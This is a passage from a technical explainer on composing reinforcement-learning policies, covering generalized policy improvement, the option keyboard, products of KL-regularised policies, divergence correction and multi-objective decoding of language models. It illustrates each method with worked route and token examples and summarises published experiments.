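The keyboard can find the middle road in the route example using only policies A and B. Suppose the player chooses the weights (−1, −1) at the start. Actions a and b then score −10 each, while c scores −8 under either policy, so GPI takes c. At the junction, the player switches to (0.5, 0.5), and GPI takes the middle road. The player would learn this sequence by trial and error because it earns 7 under the user's weights. Without the middle road, the player would learn that going to the junction earns only 4 and would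 choose a or b instead.

The user still wants speed and safety equally. The weights (−1, −1) are only a signal that happens to select c and would mislead anyone who read them as the vehicle's goals.

Barreto and colleagues tested the keyboard in a world where an agent must keep two nutrients within healthy limits by eating three types of food. Both nutrients fall at every step, so what the agent should look for keeps changing. At any moment, it may need to seek a nutrient, avoid it or ignore it. With m nutrients, this makes 3ᵐ combinations, but the agent has to learn only m behaviours, one for seeking each nutrient. The player chose among eight weightings of two behaviours. The researchers compared it with an agent that could use the two behaviours only separately and with one that learned without them. Which of these two did better depended strongly on the target levels of the nutrients,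 while the keyboard was useful in both settings shown.

In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target that moved each time the robot got there. The robot had learned to walk in three directions, 120 degrees apart. The player could combine these into four, six or eight evenly spaced directions, or into any direction. With more evenly spaced directions, the player took longer to learn but did better in the end. The robot relied mostly on a single behaviour for directions close to the original three, and on combinations for those in between. Learning was very hard for an agent that controlled the leg joints directly, because it received no reward until it happened to reach the target.

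The researchers also used the robot to compare GPI with a simpler rule, which adds up each behaviour's action values for its own goal. GPI moved the robot more effectively in the intended directions, and it gave better results even after the researchers retrained the behaviours in the way the simpler rule assumes. However, they made this comparison in only one environment.

### Choosing policies for the keyboard

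The keyboard's usefulness depends on its set of policies, which researchers call a behaviour basis. In early experiments, they designed this set by hand. Machado, Barreto and Precup (2021), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, instead derived it from the agent's movements through the environment.

Alver and Precup (2021) proved in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* that a set of independent policies, one trained for each feature, can be enough for good performance on all later tasks. However, the result requires that the agent can control each feature independently and that transitions are deterministic. The route example breaks the first condition because no route is both the fastest and the safest, so a policy for speed and a policy for safety are not enough for GPI.

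In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) propose a method that does not require these conditions. Its player receives the user's weighting as input and can pick new weights at every step.

1. Train a policy on some weighting, such as equal weights.
2. Train the player to use the stored policies for many user weightings, concentrating on corner weights, where the best available policy changes.
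3. At the corner weights, look for actions that would earn more than the player's choice. If training has succeeded, such an action means that no weights could have made the stored policies produce the optimal behaviour.
4. If there are any, train a new policy on one of the weightings where they occur, remove policies that have become redundant, and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Alegre and colleagues prove that the final keyboard is optimal for every weighting with non-negative weights that sum to 1, and that it never needs more policies than the smallest coverage set. In the route example, the method would stop with policy M alone, while the coverage set contains three policies. The two sets are the same size only if none of the policies can be replaced by a combination of the others, as in a building where each weighting requires walking down a separate corridor. The theorem doesn't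 establish how many fewer policies the keyboard needs in other cases.

The proof assumes that every training run finds an optimal policy and that the player learns the best use of the stored policies whenever one exists. Neural networks rarely meet either condition exactly. The researchers also limited each round of player training to five passes over the corner weights and looked for better actions only in a sample of recorded steps. The experiments therefore show how well an approximation works but do not confirm the theorem.

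Alegre and colleagues compared the new method with the one from 2022, which builds a coverage set and applies GPI with the user's own weights. Both had the same number of environment steps per round, but the new method spent half of them training the player. In a problem where a cart collects two kinds of ore while trying to save fuel, the new method came close to the optimum with only two or three policies. With a simulated robotic arm that moves a block to different places, its lead grew as the number of features rose from two to eight. Its total computing time was similar to that of the other methods or lower, because training and comparing fewer policies made up for the time spent on the player.

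The choice of training weightings mattered more in some problems than in others. A version that trained its policies on random weightings also did well with the cart but did worse in a driving simulation with three features. With the arm, the random version's performance got closer to the full method's as the number of features grew. More features give the player more ways to steer whatever policies it has, so the exact set matters less.

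In one run of the driving simulation, the user wanted to drive fast and stay in the rightmost lane, which was occupied at first. For the first ten steps, the player relied on a policy for driving fast. It then switched to one for driving in the right lane, and returned to the first policy after another ten steps. The player's weights hardly changed during the first ten steps, although the car constantly alternated between steering, accelerating and doing nothing.

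### What the keyboard can and cannot express

Changing the weights from state to state also lets the keyboard solve some tasks whose reward is not a weighted sum of the features. Alegre and colleagues prove that this works whenever the best action in each state is also the best action there for some weighting. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where the agent had to collect all items of one type before touching any of the other, an order that no fixed weighting can express. The player learned the task using the policies already in the basis, and learned it faster than Alver and Precup's method, while an agent that learned from scratch failed.

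Some actions are never selected, whatever the chord. Suppose four roads lead from the junction, with totals of (8, 0), (0, 8), (0, 0) and (3, 3). The last point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so one of those always scores higher, even with negative weights. No chord therefore selects (3, 3), although a user who insists on some of both features would choose it. Alegre and colleagues give a similar example, in which the keyboard fails even with a complete coverage set.

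Researchers have changed GPI in several other ways, for example to account for risk or to limit the damage from errors in the action values. These changes could in principle be combined with a better behaviour basis.

### When several agents choose separately

The guarantee for GPI assumes that a single agent makes all the decisions. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, show that it can fail when each member of a team applies GPI separately.

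For example, suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and the team has two stored policies. In one, both drivers keep left, which is worth 5 to the first driver and 4 to the second. In the other, both keep right, which is worth 4 to the first and 5 to the second. Either policy gives the team a total of 9. If each driver picks the action with the highest personal score, the first keeps left, the second keeps right, and they collide. Each score was correct only if the other driver followed the same stored policy. Zhao and Li prove that this can happen even when each agent's reward depends only on its own action, because the others' actions still affect which situation the team reaches next.

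A team can avoid this by switching policies together, so that in every state all members follow the stored team policy with the highest total score. Zhao and Li prove that the team then never does worse than its best stored policy. But the team can only use combinations of behaviour that it has stored, which is a drawback if, say, one junction in a city should prioritise throughput while another should keep queues short.

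Their own method resembles the option keyboard. It predicts each agent's successor features from what its teammates are trying to do, and a learned selector then chooses a stored policy for each agent. In a grid world and a simulation of nearly 200 traffic signals, the method did at least as well as the two fixed rules, and about as well as policies retrained for each objective.

*Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) extends GPI and its guarantee to games in which two players take turns. The policy it derives does no worse on a new task than the stored policies.

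## Multiplying the policies' action probabilities

GPI requires the action values of every stored policy. Other methods need only the policies' action probabilities, which they multiply together, so an action gets a high combined probability only if no policy gives it a very low one. For policies trained with a KL penalty, a short proof shows how much weight to give each policy. However, the proof covers complete outcomes, while agents choose one action at a time.

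### How a KL penalty shapes a policy

Let y be a complete outcome, such as a finished response or a whole route, with feature totals φ(y). If training on the weighting w with penalty strength β succeeds perfectly, the resulting policy gives y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(w·φ(y)/β) / Z.

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each outcome's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. One extra point of reward makes an outcome 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when β = 1, and 1.6 times as likely when β = 2.

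Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a belief, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward and substituting it into the training objective turns the objective into

β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ π).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if the policy equals π and negative otherwise, so π is the best policy.

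Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the outcome with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite experiments on tasks ranging from translation to code generation in which text became less fluent and less varied. Collapse also makes multiplying policies useless. In the route example, policy A would always take a and policy B would always take b, so the product of their probabilities would be zero for every route.

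The proof assumes that a policy can give any outcome any probability. This is true for a language model's response, but a vehicle cannot make favorable chance events in traffic more likely. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also notes that many practical training methods only approximate this objective, so real models match the formula only roughly.

### The rule for a new weighting

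Taking logarithms of the formula for a policy πᵢ trained on wᵢ gives

wᵢ·φ(y)/β = log πᵢ(y) − log π_ref(y) + a constant.

Comparing a trained policy with the reference policy therefore recovers the reward, up to a constant. Suppose the new weighting is a combination of the trained ones, w = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …, and all the policies had the same reference policy and the same β. Adding up their rewards gives

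log π_w(y) = Σ cᵢ log πᵢ(y) + (1 − Σ cᵢ) log π_ref(y) + a constant.

This is the same as raising each probability to the power of its coefficient, multiplying the results, and rescaling the products so they add up to 1. It requires no reward model.

The table shows the coefficients for two policies, trained on (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8).

| New weighting | First policy | Second policy | Reference policy |
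|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 |

When the weights in every weighting sum to 1, the coefficients also sum to 1 and the reference policy drops out. The last two rows keep the first row's equal balance but effectively double or halve β.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, used the rule with a single trained policy to adjust the KL penalty after training. If the policy was trained with penalty strength β, giving it the coefficient λ and the reference policy 1 − λ produces the policy that training with strength β/λ would have produced.

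### Negative coefficients

The weighting (1, 0) lies outside the range between the two trained weightings, so the rule subtracts a multiple of one policy's log-probabilities from a multiple of the other's, which magnifies errors. If each log-probability can be off by up to ε, the mixture for (0.5, 0.5) is off by at most ε before rescaling, while the mixture for (1, 0) can be off by 1.67ε. With policies trained on (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the coefficients for (1, 0) are 3 and −2, so the error can reach 5ε.

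Subtraction is especially risky for responses that should almost never occur. Suppose the second policy gives a nonsensical response a probability 1,000 times too low. This error does no harm when the policy acts alone, but a coefficient of −0.33 makes the response 10 times too likely in the mixture, and a coefficient of −2 makes it a million times too likely.

Liu and colleagues give an example with λ far outside the range. They asked a 7-billion-parameter model how to make a fake credit card. With λ = 0, which is the reference policy alone, it gave instructions. With λ = 1 it warned against the idea. With λ = 10 it still did, but the text started to lose coherence.

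*DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same rule to image generators that gradually remove noise from a picture, drawing each step from a normal distribution. Results are most stable for λ between 0 and 1. Above 1, the combined distribution may not exist. For example, suppose the trained model has a variance of 1 and the reference model a variance of 1/3. The rule combines the inverses of the variances, so λ = 2 gives an inverse variance of 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative.

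### Why multiplying step by step goes wrong

A language model has too many possible responses to multiply the policies' probabilities for every one. The practical shortcut is to multiply their probabilities for each possible next action, rescale the products to sum to 1, pick an action and repeat. This gives a different policy from multiplying the probabilities of complete responses.

In the route example with β = 1 and a reference policy that is equally likely to take any complete route, the penalty stops policy A from always taking a. Policy A now takes a on 84% of trips and c on 16%, and almost never takes b. Policy B does the same with a and b swapped. For a user with equal weights, the rule gives each policy a coefficient of 0.5.

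| Probability of taking c at the start | With the middle road | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 50% |
| Correct policy for equal weights | 80% | 27% |
| Multiplying step by step | 93% | 91% |

Without the middle road, going to the junction is a mistake, and the correct policy does it less often than the reference policy. Multiplying the policies' action probabilities at each step makes this mistake much more frequent.

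The error arises because each policy's probability for c depends on what that policy would do next. Policy A gives c a fair chance because the fast road scores 8 on speed, and policy B because the careful road scores 8 on safety. The vehicle can only take one of them. In the product over complete routes, c counts for

√(A(c) × B(c)) × overlap,

where the overlap is the sum, over the roads at the junction, of √(A(road) × B(road)). It is 1 if the two policies choose among the roads with the same probabilities, and close to 0 if they almost never take the same one. Here it is 0.296 with the middle road and 0.037 without. Actions a and b end the trip, so their overlap is 1. The shortcut leaves this factor out and therefore favours c.

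Multiplying the policies' action probabilities is exact at the junction because nothing follows the choice of road. The combined policy takes the middle road 91% of the time, as the correct policy does.

### The same error in text

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They gave it two openings, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for endings that are likely after both. Multiplying the probabilities token by token gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." This happens because a word like "a" is a likely next token after either opening, even though the endings that begin with it are unlikely overall.

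The researchers scored 200 endings both ways and compared the scores with GPT-2's probabilities after a third opening, "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for products of whole endings and 0.090 for token-by-token products, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, writes several texts in parallel. It extends each one by a token, then adjusts its weight for the difference between the shortcut and the true product. When the weights become too uneven, it copies promising texts and drops others. The result approaches the exact product as the number of texts grows. In the route example without the middle road, the shortcut would send 91 of 100 simulated vehicles to the junction. Each of those 91 would get 0.037 times the weight of a vehicle that took a or b, which lowers the share of c to the correct 27%.

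Chan and colleagues tested this with ten parallel texts on five tasks, including database queries, school mathematics and sorting words. They combined two prompts for one model or two different models, rather than policies trained on different rewards. Combinations that favour agreement, such as the product, generally beat the better of the two originals, except on multiple-choice questions. Averaging the probabilities of complete answers cannot beat the better original, because the expected accuracy is then the mean of the two originals' accuracies. Closer approximations to the combinations that favour agreement were mostly more accurate. But generating several texts takes more computation, and the tests did not cover reasoning models or open-ended writing, where trade-offs between rewards such as helpfulness and harmlessness often matter.

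### Averaging optimal action values

Averaging the policies' action values leads to the same error, even without a KL penalty. In the original route example, c has a value of 8 for each policy under that policy's own weighting, so its average is 8. Since a and b each average 5, the vehicle chooses c and goes to the junction whether or not the middle road exists. It then takes the best route from there, which at equal weights earns only 7 with the middle road and 4 without it. GPI with the same two policies earns 5 in both cases.

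Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the coefficients are not negative, the weighted sum of optimal action values is never below the true optimal value for the combined reward. Each optimal value in the sum is the most the agent can expect from one reward if it pursues only that reward from then on, and no policy for the combined reward can do better than that on any of them.

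GPI underestimates instead, because it scores actions as if the agent will continue with an old policy. For c at equal weights, GPI's estimate is 4 and the average is 8, so the true value must lie between them. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest using such limits to correct implausible estimates while an agent learns a new task.

### A case where combination is exact

In *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, Todorov (2009) identified a class of problems whose solutions can be combined without error. In each problem, the agent minimizes the sum of running costs, a KL penalty for departing from how it would move without control, and a final cost that depends on where it stops. The problems differ only in their final cost.

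The desirability of a state is exp(−v), where v is the lowest expected cost from that state onwards. Todorov showed that desirability obeys a linear equation. So if exp(−final cost) in a new problem is a weighted sum of the exp(−final cost) terms from solved problems, each state's desirability in the new problem is the sum of its desirabilities in the solved problems, with the same weights. The best policy for the new problem is a weighted average of the old policies' action probabilities, in which each policy's share is proportional to its problem's weight times the current state's desirability in that problem.

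This solves a different problem from the one a user with equal weights has. In the route example, mixing A and B equally in this way would optimise the reward

log(½ exp(speed) + ½ exp(safety)),

which is 9.3 for routes a and b and 7 for the middle road. A route scores well if it is either fast or safe. When Todorov combined two targets for a simulated arm, it moved to one or the other depending on where it started, and could change targets if something pushed it. *Will it Blend?* (2018) extends this kind of exact combination to action values in reinforcement learning.

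### Averaging action values on robots

In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) argue that robots more often need to satisfy several goals together, such as reaching a target and avoiding an obstacle. They trained policies with a bonus for randomness, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a reference policy that picks every action equally often. The soft action values, Q, include the bonuses the agent will earn later. A policy's probability for an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), so averaging two policies' soft action values is the same as multiplying their probabilities at each step.

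The researchers proved that the average is never too low, and that it is too high by at most the largest total disagreement between the two policies that could build up after the action. They measure disagreement by the Rényi divergence, a multiple of the negative logarithm of the overlap. Adding up these limits over the states the combined policy is likely to visit gives a bound on how much reward it loses. The loss is small if the policies agree in those states, or if the choices that affect one policy's reward don't affect the other's. Two different deterministic policies have an infinite divergence, so the bound doesn't limit the loss from combining them. Haarnoja and colleagues expect the bound to be quite loose in any case.

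In the first test, a simulated arm pushed a cylinder. One policy pushed it to a given horizontal position, another pushed it to a given vertical position, and the combined policy had to push it to the point that matched both. The table shows the average distance from the target.

| Target | Averaged soft values | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Bottom middle | 0.09 | 0.12 |
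| Bottom right | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between results. The combined policies needed no new data from the environment, although the researchers had to train a network to pick actions according to the averaged values. Averaging also worked reasonably well for deterministic policies, which the bound doesn't cover. This task suits the method, because a policy rewarded only for the horizontal position doesn't constrain the vertical position.

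They then trained one policy on a real robot arm to stack Lego blocks, which took less than two hours, and another to avoid an obstacle while moving towards the target block. With the obstacle in place, they ran each policy and the combined policy ten times. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the blocks in three trials. The avoidance policy never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten trials. Here too, one movement could satisfy both goals, so the test doesn't show what happens when the policies' plans are incompatible.

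### Divergence correction

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, proposed learning the overestimate and subtracting it. For two policies with weights b and 1 − b, the exact soft action value is

Q(s, a) = b Q₁(s, a) + (1 − b) Q₂(s, a) − C(s, a),

where the correction C satisfies

C(s, a) = −βγ × E[log Σ π₁(a′)ᵇ π₂(a′)¹⁻ᵇ exp(−C(s′, a′)/β)].

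The sum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. Without C on the right-hand side, the sum would be the overlap of the two policies in that state. Including C also accounts for disagreements in later states.

In the penalised route example, the correction is zero at the junction, because the trip ends after the next road. The correction for c is then the negative logarithm of the overlap.

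| Action c at equal weights | Average of soft values | Correction | Exact soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the middle road | 7.2 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Without it | 7.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Actions a and b have a value of 5 in both cases. With the corrected values, the vehicle takes c with the right probabilities, 80% and 27%.

An agent can learn C from the data it collected while training the original policies. Unlike learning successor features, this doesn't require observing every reward feature at each step. But C depends on b, so one network has to learn it for all values of b. Each pair of policies also needs its own correction. The theorem extends to more than two policies, but Hunt and colleagues warn that the correction may become harder to estimate, and that GPI may be more practical for combining many.

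In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues generalised the correction to any reference policy and to combinations of rewards other than weighted sums. They showed that the correction is itself the optimal value function of another task, so standard methods can learn it. In a small maze with known rules, calculating the correction took fewer rounds than solving the combined task directly. Finding the correction still means solving a new problem, although the old policies provide a head start.

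### Comparison with GPI

Hunt and colleagues adapted GPI to policies with a bonus for randomness and compared it with plain averaging and with divergence correction on three kinds of task. In the first, the two goals are incompatible, such as going left and going right. In the second, they are compatible, such as going left and going up. The third, which they call "tricky", has a separate reward of 1 for each policy in one area and a shared reward of 0.75 in another. At equal weights, each separate reward is worth only 0.5, so the shared one is best, but neither policy has learned to go to it.

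| Task at equal weights | GPI | Plain averaging | Divergence correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, incompatible goals | good | poor | good |
| Grid, compatible goals | inconsistent | good | good |
| Grid, tricky | poor | poor | good |
| Moving point, tricky | poor | poor | good |
| Arm with five joints, tricky | mostly misses the shared reward | mostly misses the shared reward | good |
| Jumping ball, tricky | mostly good | poor | good |
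| Four-legged robot, tricky | good | poor | good |
| Four-legged robot, incompatible goals | good | poor | good |

With incompatible goals, averaging left the four-legged robot between the two targets, while GPI took it to one of them. With compatible goals, GPI did not consistently collect both rewards on the grid. It did find the shared reward with the ball and the four-legged robot, but its results depended noticeably on the size of the randomness bonus. Divergence correction matched or beat the other two methods on every task. All these tests combined only two policies, and the researchers helped the agents explore during training.

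They also tried a version that needs less computation, which learns the correction only for b = 0.5 and multiplies it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights. This would be exact if both policies drew their actions from normal distributions with the same variance and the correction were the same for every action, but neither condition usually holds. In the route example without the middle road, the approximate correction for c at weights (0.8, 0.2) is 2.1, while the exact one is 1.6. In the simulations, the approximate version did almost as well as the full one, except with the moving point. It did well there too once the researchers stopped its estimates from falling below GPI's.

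## Adding the next-token predictions of several language models

In a language model, multiplying the policies' action probabilities at each step amounts to adding their logits. Shi and colleagues call this multi-objective decoding. A developer trains one model per reward, all with the same KL penalty and reference policy. The user's weights apply only when the models generate text, so changing the weights requires no retraining.

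### How multi-objective decoding works

To write a response, the program

1. runs every single-reward model on the prompt and the text so far,
2. multiplies each model's logits by the user's weight for its reward and adds them up,
3. appends the token with the highest total, and
4. does the same with the longer text until the response is complete.

A model's logits differ from its log-probabilities only by a number that is the same for every token, so adding logits ranks tokens in the same order as multiplying probabilities.

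Suppose someone who is locked out asks how to open the door. In the reply, "Use" would begin instructions for picking the lock, "Call" would begin advice to call a locksmith, and "Sorry" would begin a refusal.

| First token | Helpful model | Harmless model | Product at (0.5, 0.5) | Product at (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 70% | 2% | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Call | 28% | 28% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sorry | 2% | 70% | 0.12 | 0.04 |

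At equal weights, the response starts with "Call", which is neither model's first choice. Averaging the two models' probabilities would instead make "Use" and "Sorry" the most likely, at 36% each. With the product, the response starts with "Use" once the weight on helpfulness exceeds about 0.74.

Shi and colleagues prove that if each model is optimal for its own reward and the program could search all complete responses, it would find one for which no other response with an equal or higher weighted reward is more likely under the reference policy. Picking one token at a time only approximates this search, and it can fail in the same way as the vehicle that heads for the junction because policies A and B each have a different reason to go there. The algorithm can also keep several partial responses and compare them later, but it kept only one in the main experiments.

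### Penalties other than KL

The KL penalty used so far averages over responses that the trained policy writes. Some training methods use another measure of distance from the reference policy, and Shi and colleagues derive a combination rule for each of several measures. With the forward KL divergence, which averages over responses that the reference policy writes, the score of a text is the weighted harmonic mean of its probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on under the models:

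1 / (w₁/p₁ + w₂/p₂ + …).

A family of measures called α-divergences lies between the two, with the rule

(w₁/p₁^α + w₂/p₂^α + …)^(−1/α).

The closer α is to 1, the more a low probability from one model lowers a text's score. With equal weights, the rules give these scores in the lock example.

| Penalty in training | "Use" or "Sorry" | "Call" |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
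| Forward KL | 0.04 | 0.28 |

The ordinary and forward KL rules also differ after the first token, because the probabilities in these formulas are for the whole text up to and including the next token. The probability of the earlier text is a common factor that cancels out under the ordinary KL rule, but it does not cancel under the forward KL rule. If the harmless model gives the earlier text a tenth of the probability that the helpful model gives it, the harmless model's term counts ten times as much in choosing the next token. The user's weights then no longer fully determine each model's influence.

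Shi and colleagues tried four penalties on a 7-billion-parameter model, using one dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Adding predictions generally beat averaging the models' parameters under all four. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, they used the ordinary KL rule because the exact rule for that penalty risked numerical errors.

### Why the models need a penalty

Without any penalty, training can produce policies that lack the information needed to combine them. Shi and colleagues show this with two cases, each with four possible responses and two rewards. The third and fourth responses swap rewards between the cases.

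| Response | Rewards in case 1 | Rewards in case 2 | Average in case 1 | Average in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Fourth | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 | ½ | 0 |

In both cases, a policy trained on the first reward always gives the first response, and one trained on the second reward always gives the second. At equal weights, the best response is the fourth in case 1 and the third in case 2. But a combination method that uses only the policies receives the same input in both cases, so it must behave the same way in both and do worse than the best response in at least one.

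A KL penalty solves this problem. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives all four responses equally often, the first policy in case 1 gives the fourth response 29% of the time and the third 17%. In case 2, these percentages are swapped. Multiplying the policies' probabilities then makes the right response the most likely in each case.

The important property of the penalty is its slope near zero probability. The KL penalty becomes infinitely steep there, so the best policy never rules out a response that the reference policy can give. Penalties with this property are called barrier functions. Total variation and the chi-squared divergence, two other measures of distance, are not barrier functions. Shi and colleagues prove that for any penalty that is not a barrier function and any combination method, some rewards make the loss arbitrarily large.

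### Imperfect models

Training never reaches the optimal policy exactly. Suppose every model's log-probability for every complete response is within L of the optimal policy's, and the KL divergence from the reference policy to each trained and each optimal policy is at most C. Shi and colleagues prove that the exact product then falls short of the best penalised reward, divided by β, by at most

2 × exp(C) × L.

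With L = 0.1 and C = 1, this bound is 0.54. The factor exp(C) is unnecessary, because the product's log-probabilities are off by at most L before rescaling, and rescaling adds at most another L. The shortfall is therefore at most 2L, or 0.2 in this example.

Even the tighter bound is hard to use for long texts, because L applies to complete responses. An error of 0.01 per token can add up to 2 over 200 tokens. The bound also covers only the exact product, so it does not include the additional error from choosing one token at a time.

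To see how much imperfect training matters in practice, Shi and colleagues stopped training early on three models, one each for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. They averaged the responses' scores on five qualities. Adding predictions scored higher than averaging parameters under all four penalties, for example 59.5 to 57.8 with the KL penalty. It scored higher than the best single model under two of the penalties and lower under the other two.

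Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Merge and Guide* that this kind of mixing relies too heavily on the single-reward models. In one of their experiments, a model trained only on factuality moved away from the reference policy so quickly that training had to stop early. Models trained mostly on factuality, with some weight on other rewards, were more factual. This suggests training the stored models on mixed weightings such as (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The product rule allows this but then needs negative coefficients for users who care about only one reward.

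### Results with Llama 2

In their main experiments, from 2024, Shi and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. To summarise Reddit posts, they trained one model on summary quality and another on faithfulness to the post. They compared adding predictions, averaging parameters and retraining on each of eleven weightings. Adding predictions generally gave the best trade-offs. If training were perfect, no combination could beat retraining on the penalised reward, so the retrained models were probably not optimal.

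For a general assistant, Shi and colleagues trained models on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Adding predictions beat averaging parameters for every pair of rewards but did worse than retraining when balancing harmlessness against humour. With equal weights on all three rewards, adding predictions scored 0.44 and averaging parameters scored 0.39, which they report as a 12.8% improvement. That percentage depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which is arbitrary. Adding one point to every reward would change the scores to 1.44 and 1.39, and the improvement to 3.6%.

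Adding predictions gave the higher weighted reward for seven of the ten mixed weightings of the three rewards. The table below shows six of them. Its last column gives the score of the best single-reward model, calculated from the average rewards that Shi and colleagues report for each model.

| Weights on helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | Added predictions | Averaged parameters | Best single-reward model |
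|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 (humour) |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 (harmlessness) |
| equal | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 (humour) |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 (humour) |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 (humour) |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 (helpfulness) |

At all ten weightings, the best single-reward model would have earned a higher weighted reward than either way of combining the three models. At equal weights, for example, the humour model's score of 1.64 on humour outweighs its poor helpfulness. These results are consistent with the theory, which is about reward minus the KL penalty, because a mixture may stay closer to the reference policy. Shi and colleagues couldn't measure this distance directly, since their method selects single responses instead of defining a distribution to sample from. A user may also prefer the mixture's more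 balanced responses.

At all ten weightings, adding the models' predictions gave less helpful but more harmless and more humorous responses than averaging their parameters. Which method looks better therefore depends on how much the user values helpfulness.

### Mixing models with different skills

Shi and colleagues also combined three models from the Tülu 2 family: a 7-billion-parameter model for coding and two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one on general feedback. The coding model was trained only on example answers, without a reward, so to apply the rule to it they assume that such training implicitly maximises some reward. The scores are from tests of coding, school mathematics, general reasoning and toxic output. Higher scores are better except for toxic output.

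| Model or weights (coding, safety, feedback) | Coding | Mathematics | Reasoning | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| Feedback model | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.6 |

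Shi and colleagues report that the last combination improves reasoning, mathematics and coding by 7.9% to 33.3%, but these figures compare it only with the coding model. The 33.3% gain is in mathematics, where the combination still scores below the other two models. It beats all three models on reasoning and coding.

The equal mixture has the best reasoning score in the table, but it is worse at coding than any of the three models alone. In a program, a single wrong token can make everything after it useless, and the equal mixture gives two thirds of the weight to the two models that are weaker at coding.

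### Comparison with training on the combined reward

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) ran the most direct later test of the rule in *PoEM*. They asked whether adding the predictions of existing models can show what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce. They also trained a model on each new reward, so they could compare behaviour as well as scores. Most of their models were versions of Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

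One experiment mixed a model trained to solve mathematics problems correctly with another trained to control the length of its answers. For three combinations of the two rewards, the mixture's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of that of a model trained on the combined reward, and its average response length was within 15 tokens. The best single-reward model differed from the model trained on the combined reward by up to 10 percentage points or 88 tokens. When the rewards came from learned reward models, such as those for helpfulness and harmlessness, mixtures achieved 78% to 108% of the reward gain from training on the combined reward.

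The researchers also measured how far each mixture's next-token probabilities were from those of the model trained on the combined reward. In the following table, a distance of 1 means the mixture is as far from that model as the reference policy is. Of the methods in the first column, GRPO and PPO train on responses the model writes during training, while DPO uses a fixed set of better and worse responses.

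| How the models were trained | Combined rewards tested | Median distance | Mixture closer than the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, on rewards computed by a program | 32 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| DPO, on rewards computed by a program | 32 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| PPO, on four general reward models | 8 | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
| PPO, on helpfulness and harmlessness | 3 | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

The mixtures of DPO models achieved similar rewards to the trained models but behaved differently, so a high reward does not prove that mixing reproduces retraining. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that models trained on fixed responses may be unable to reproduce the combined policy.

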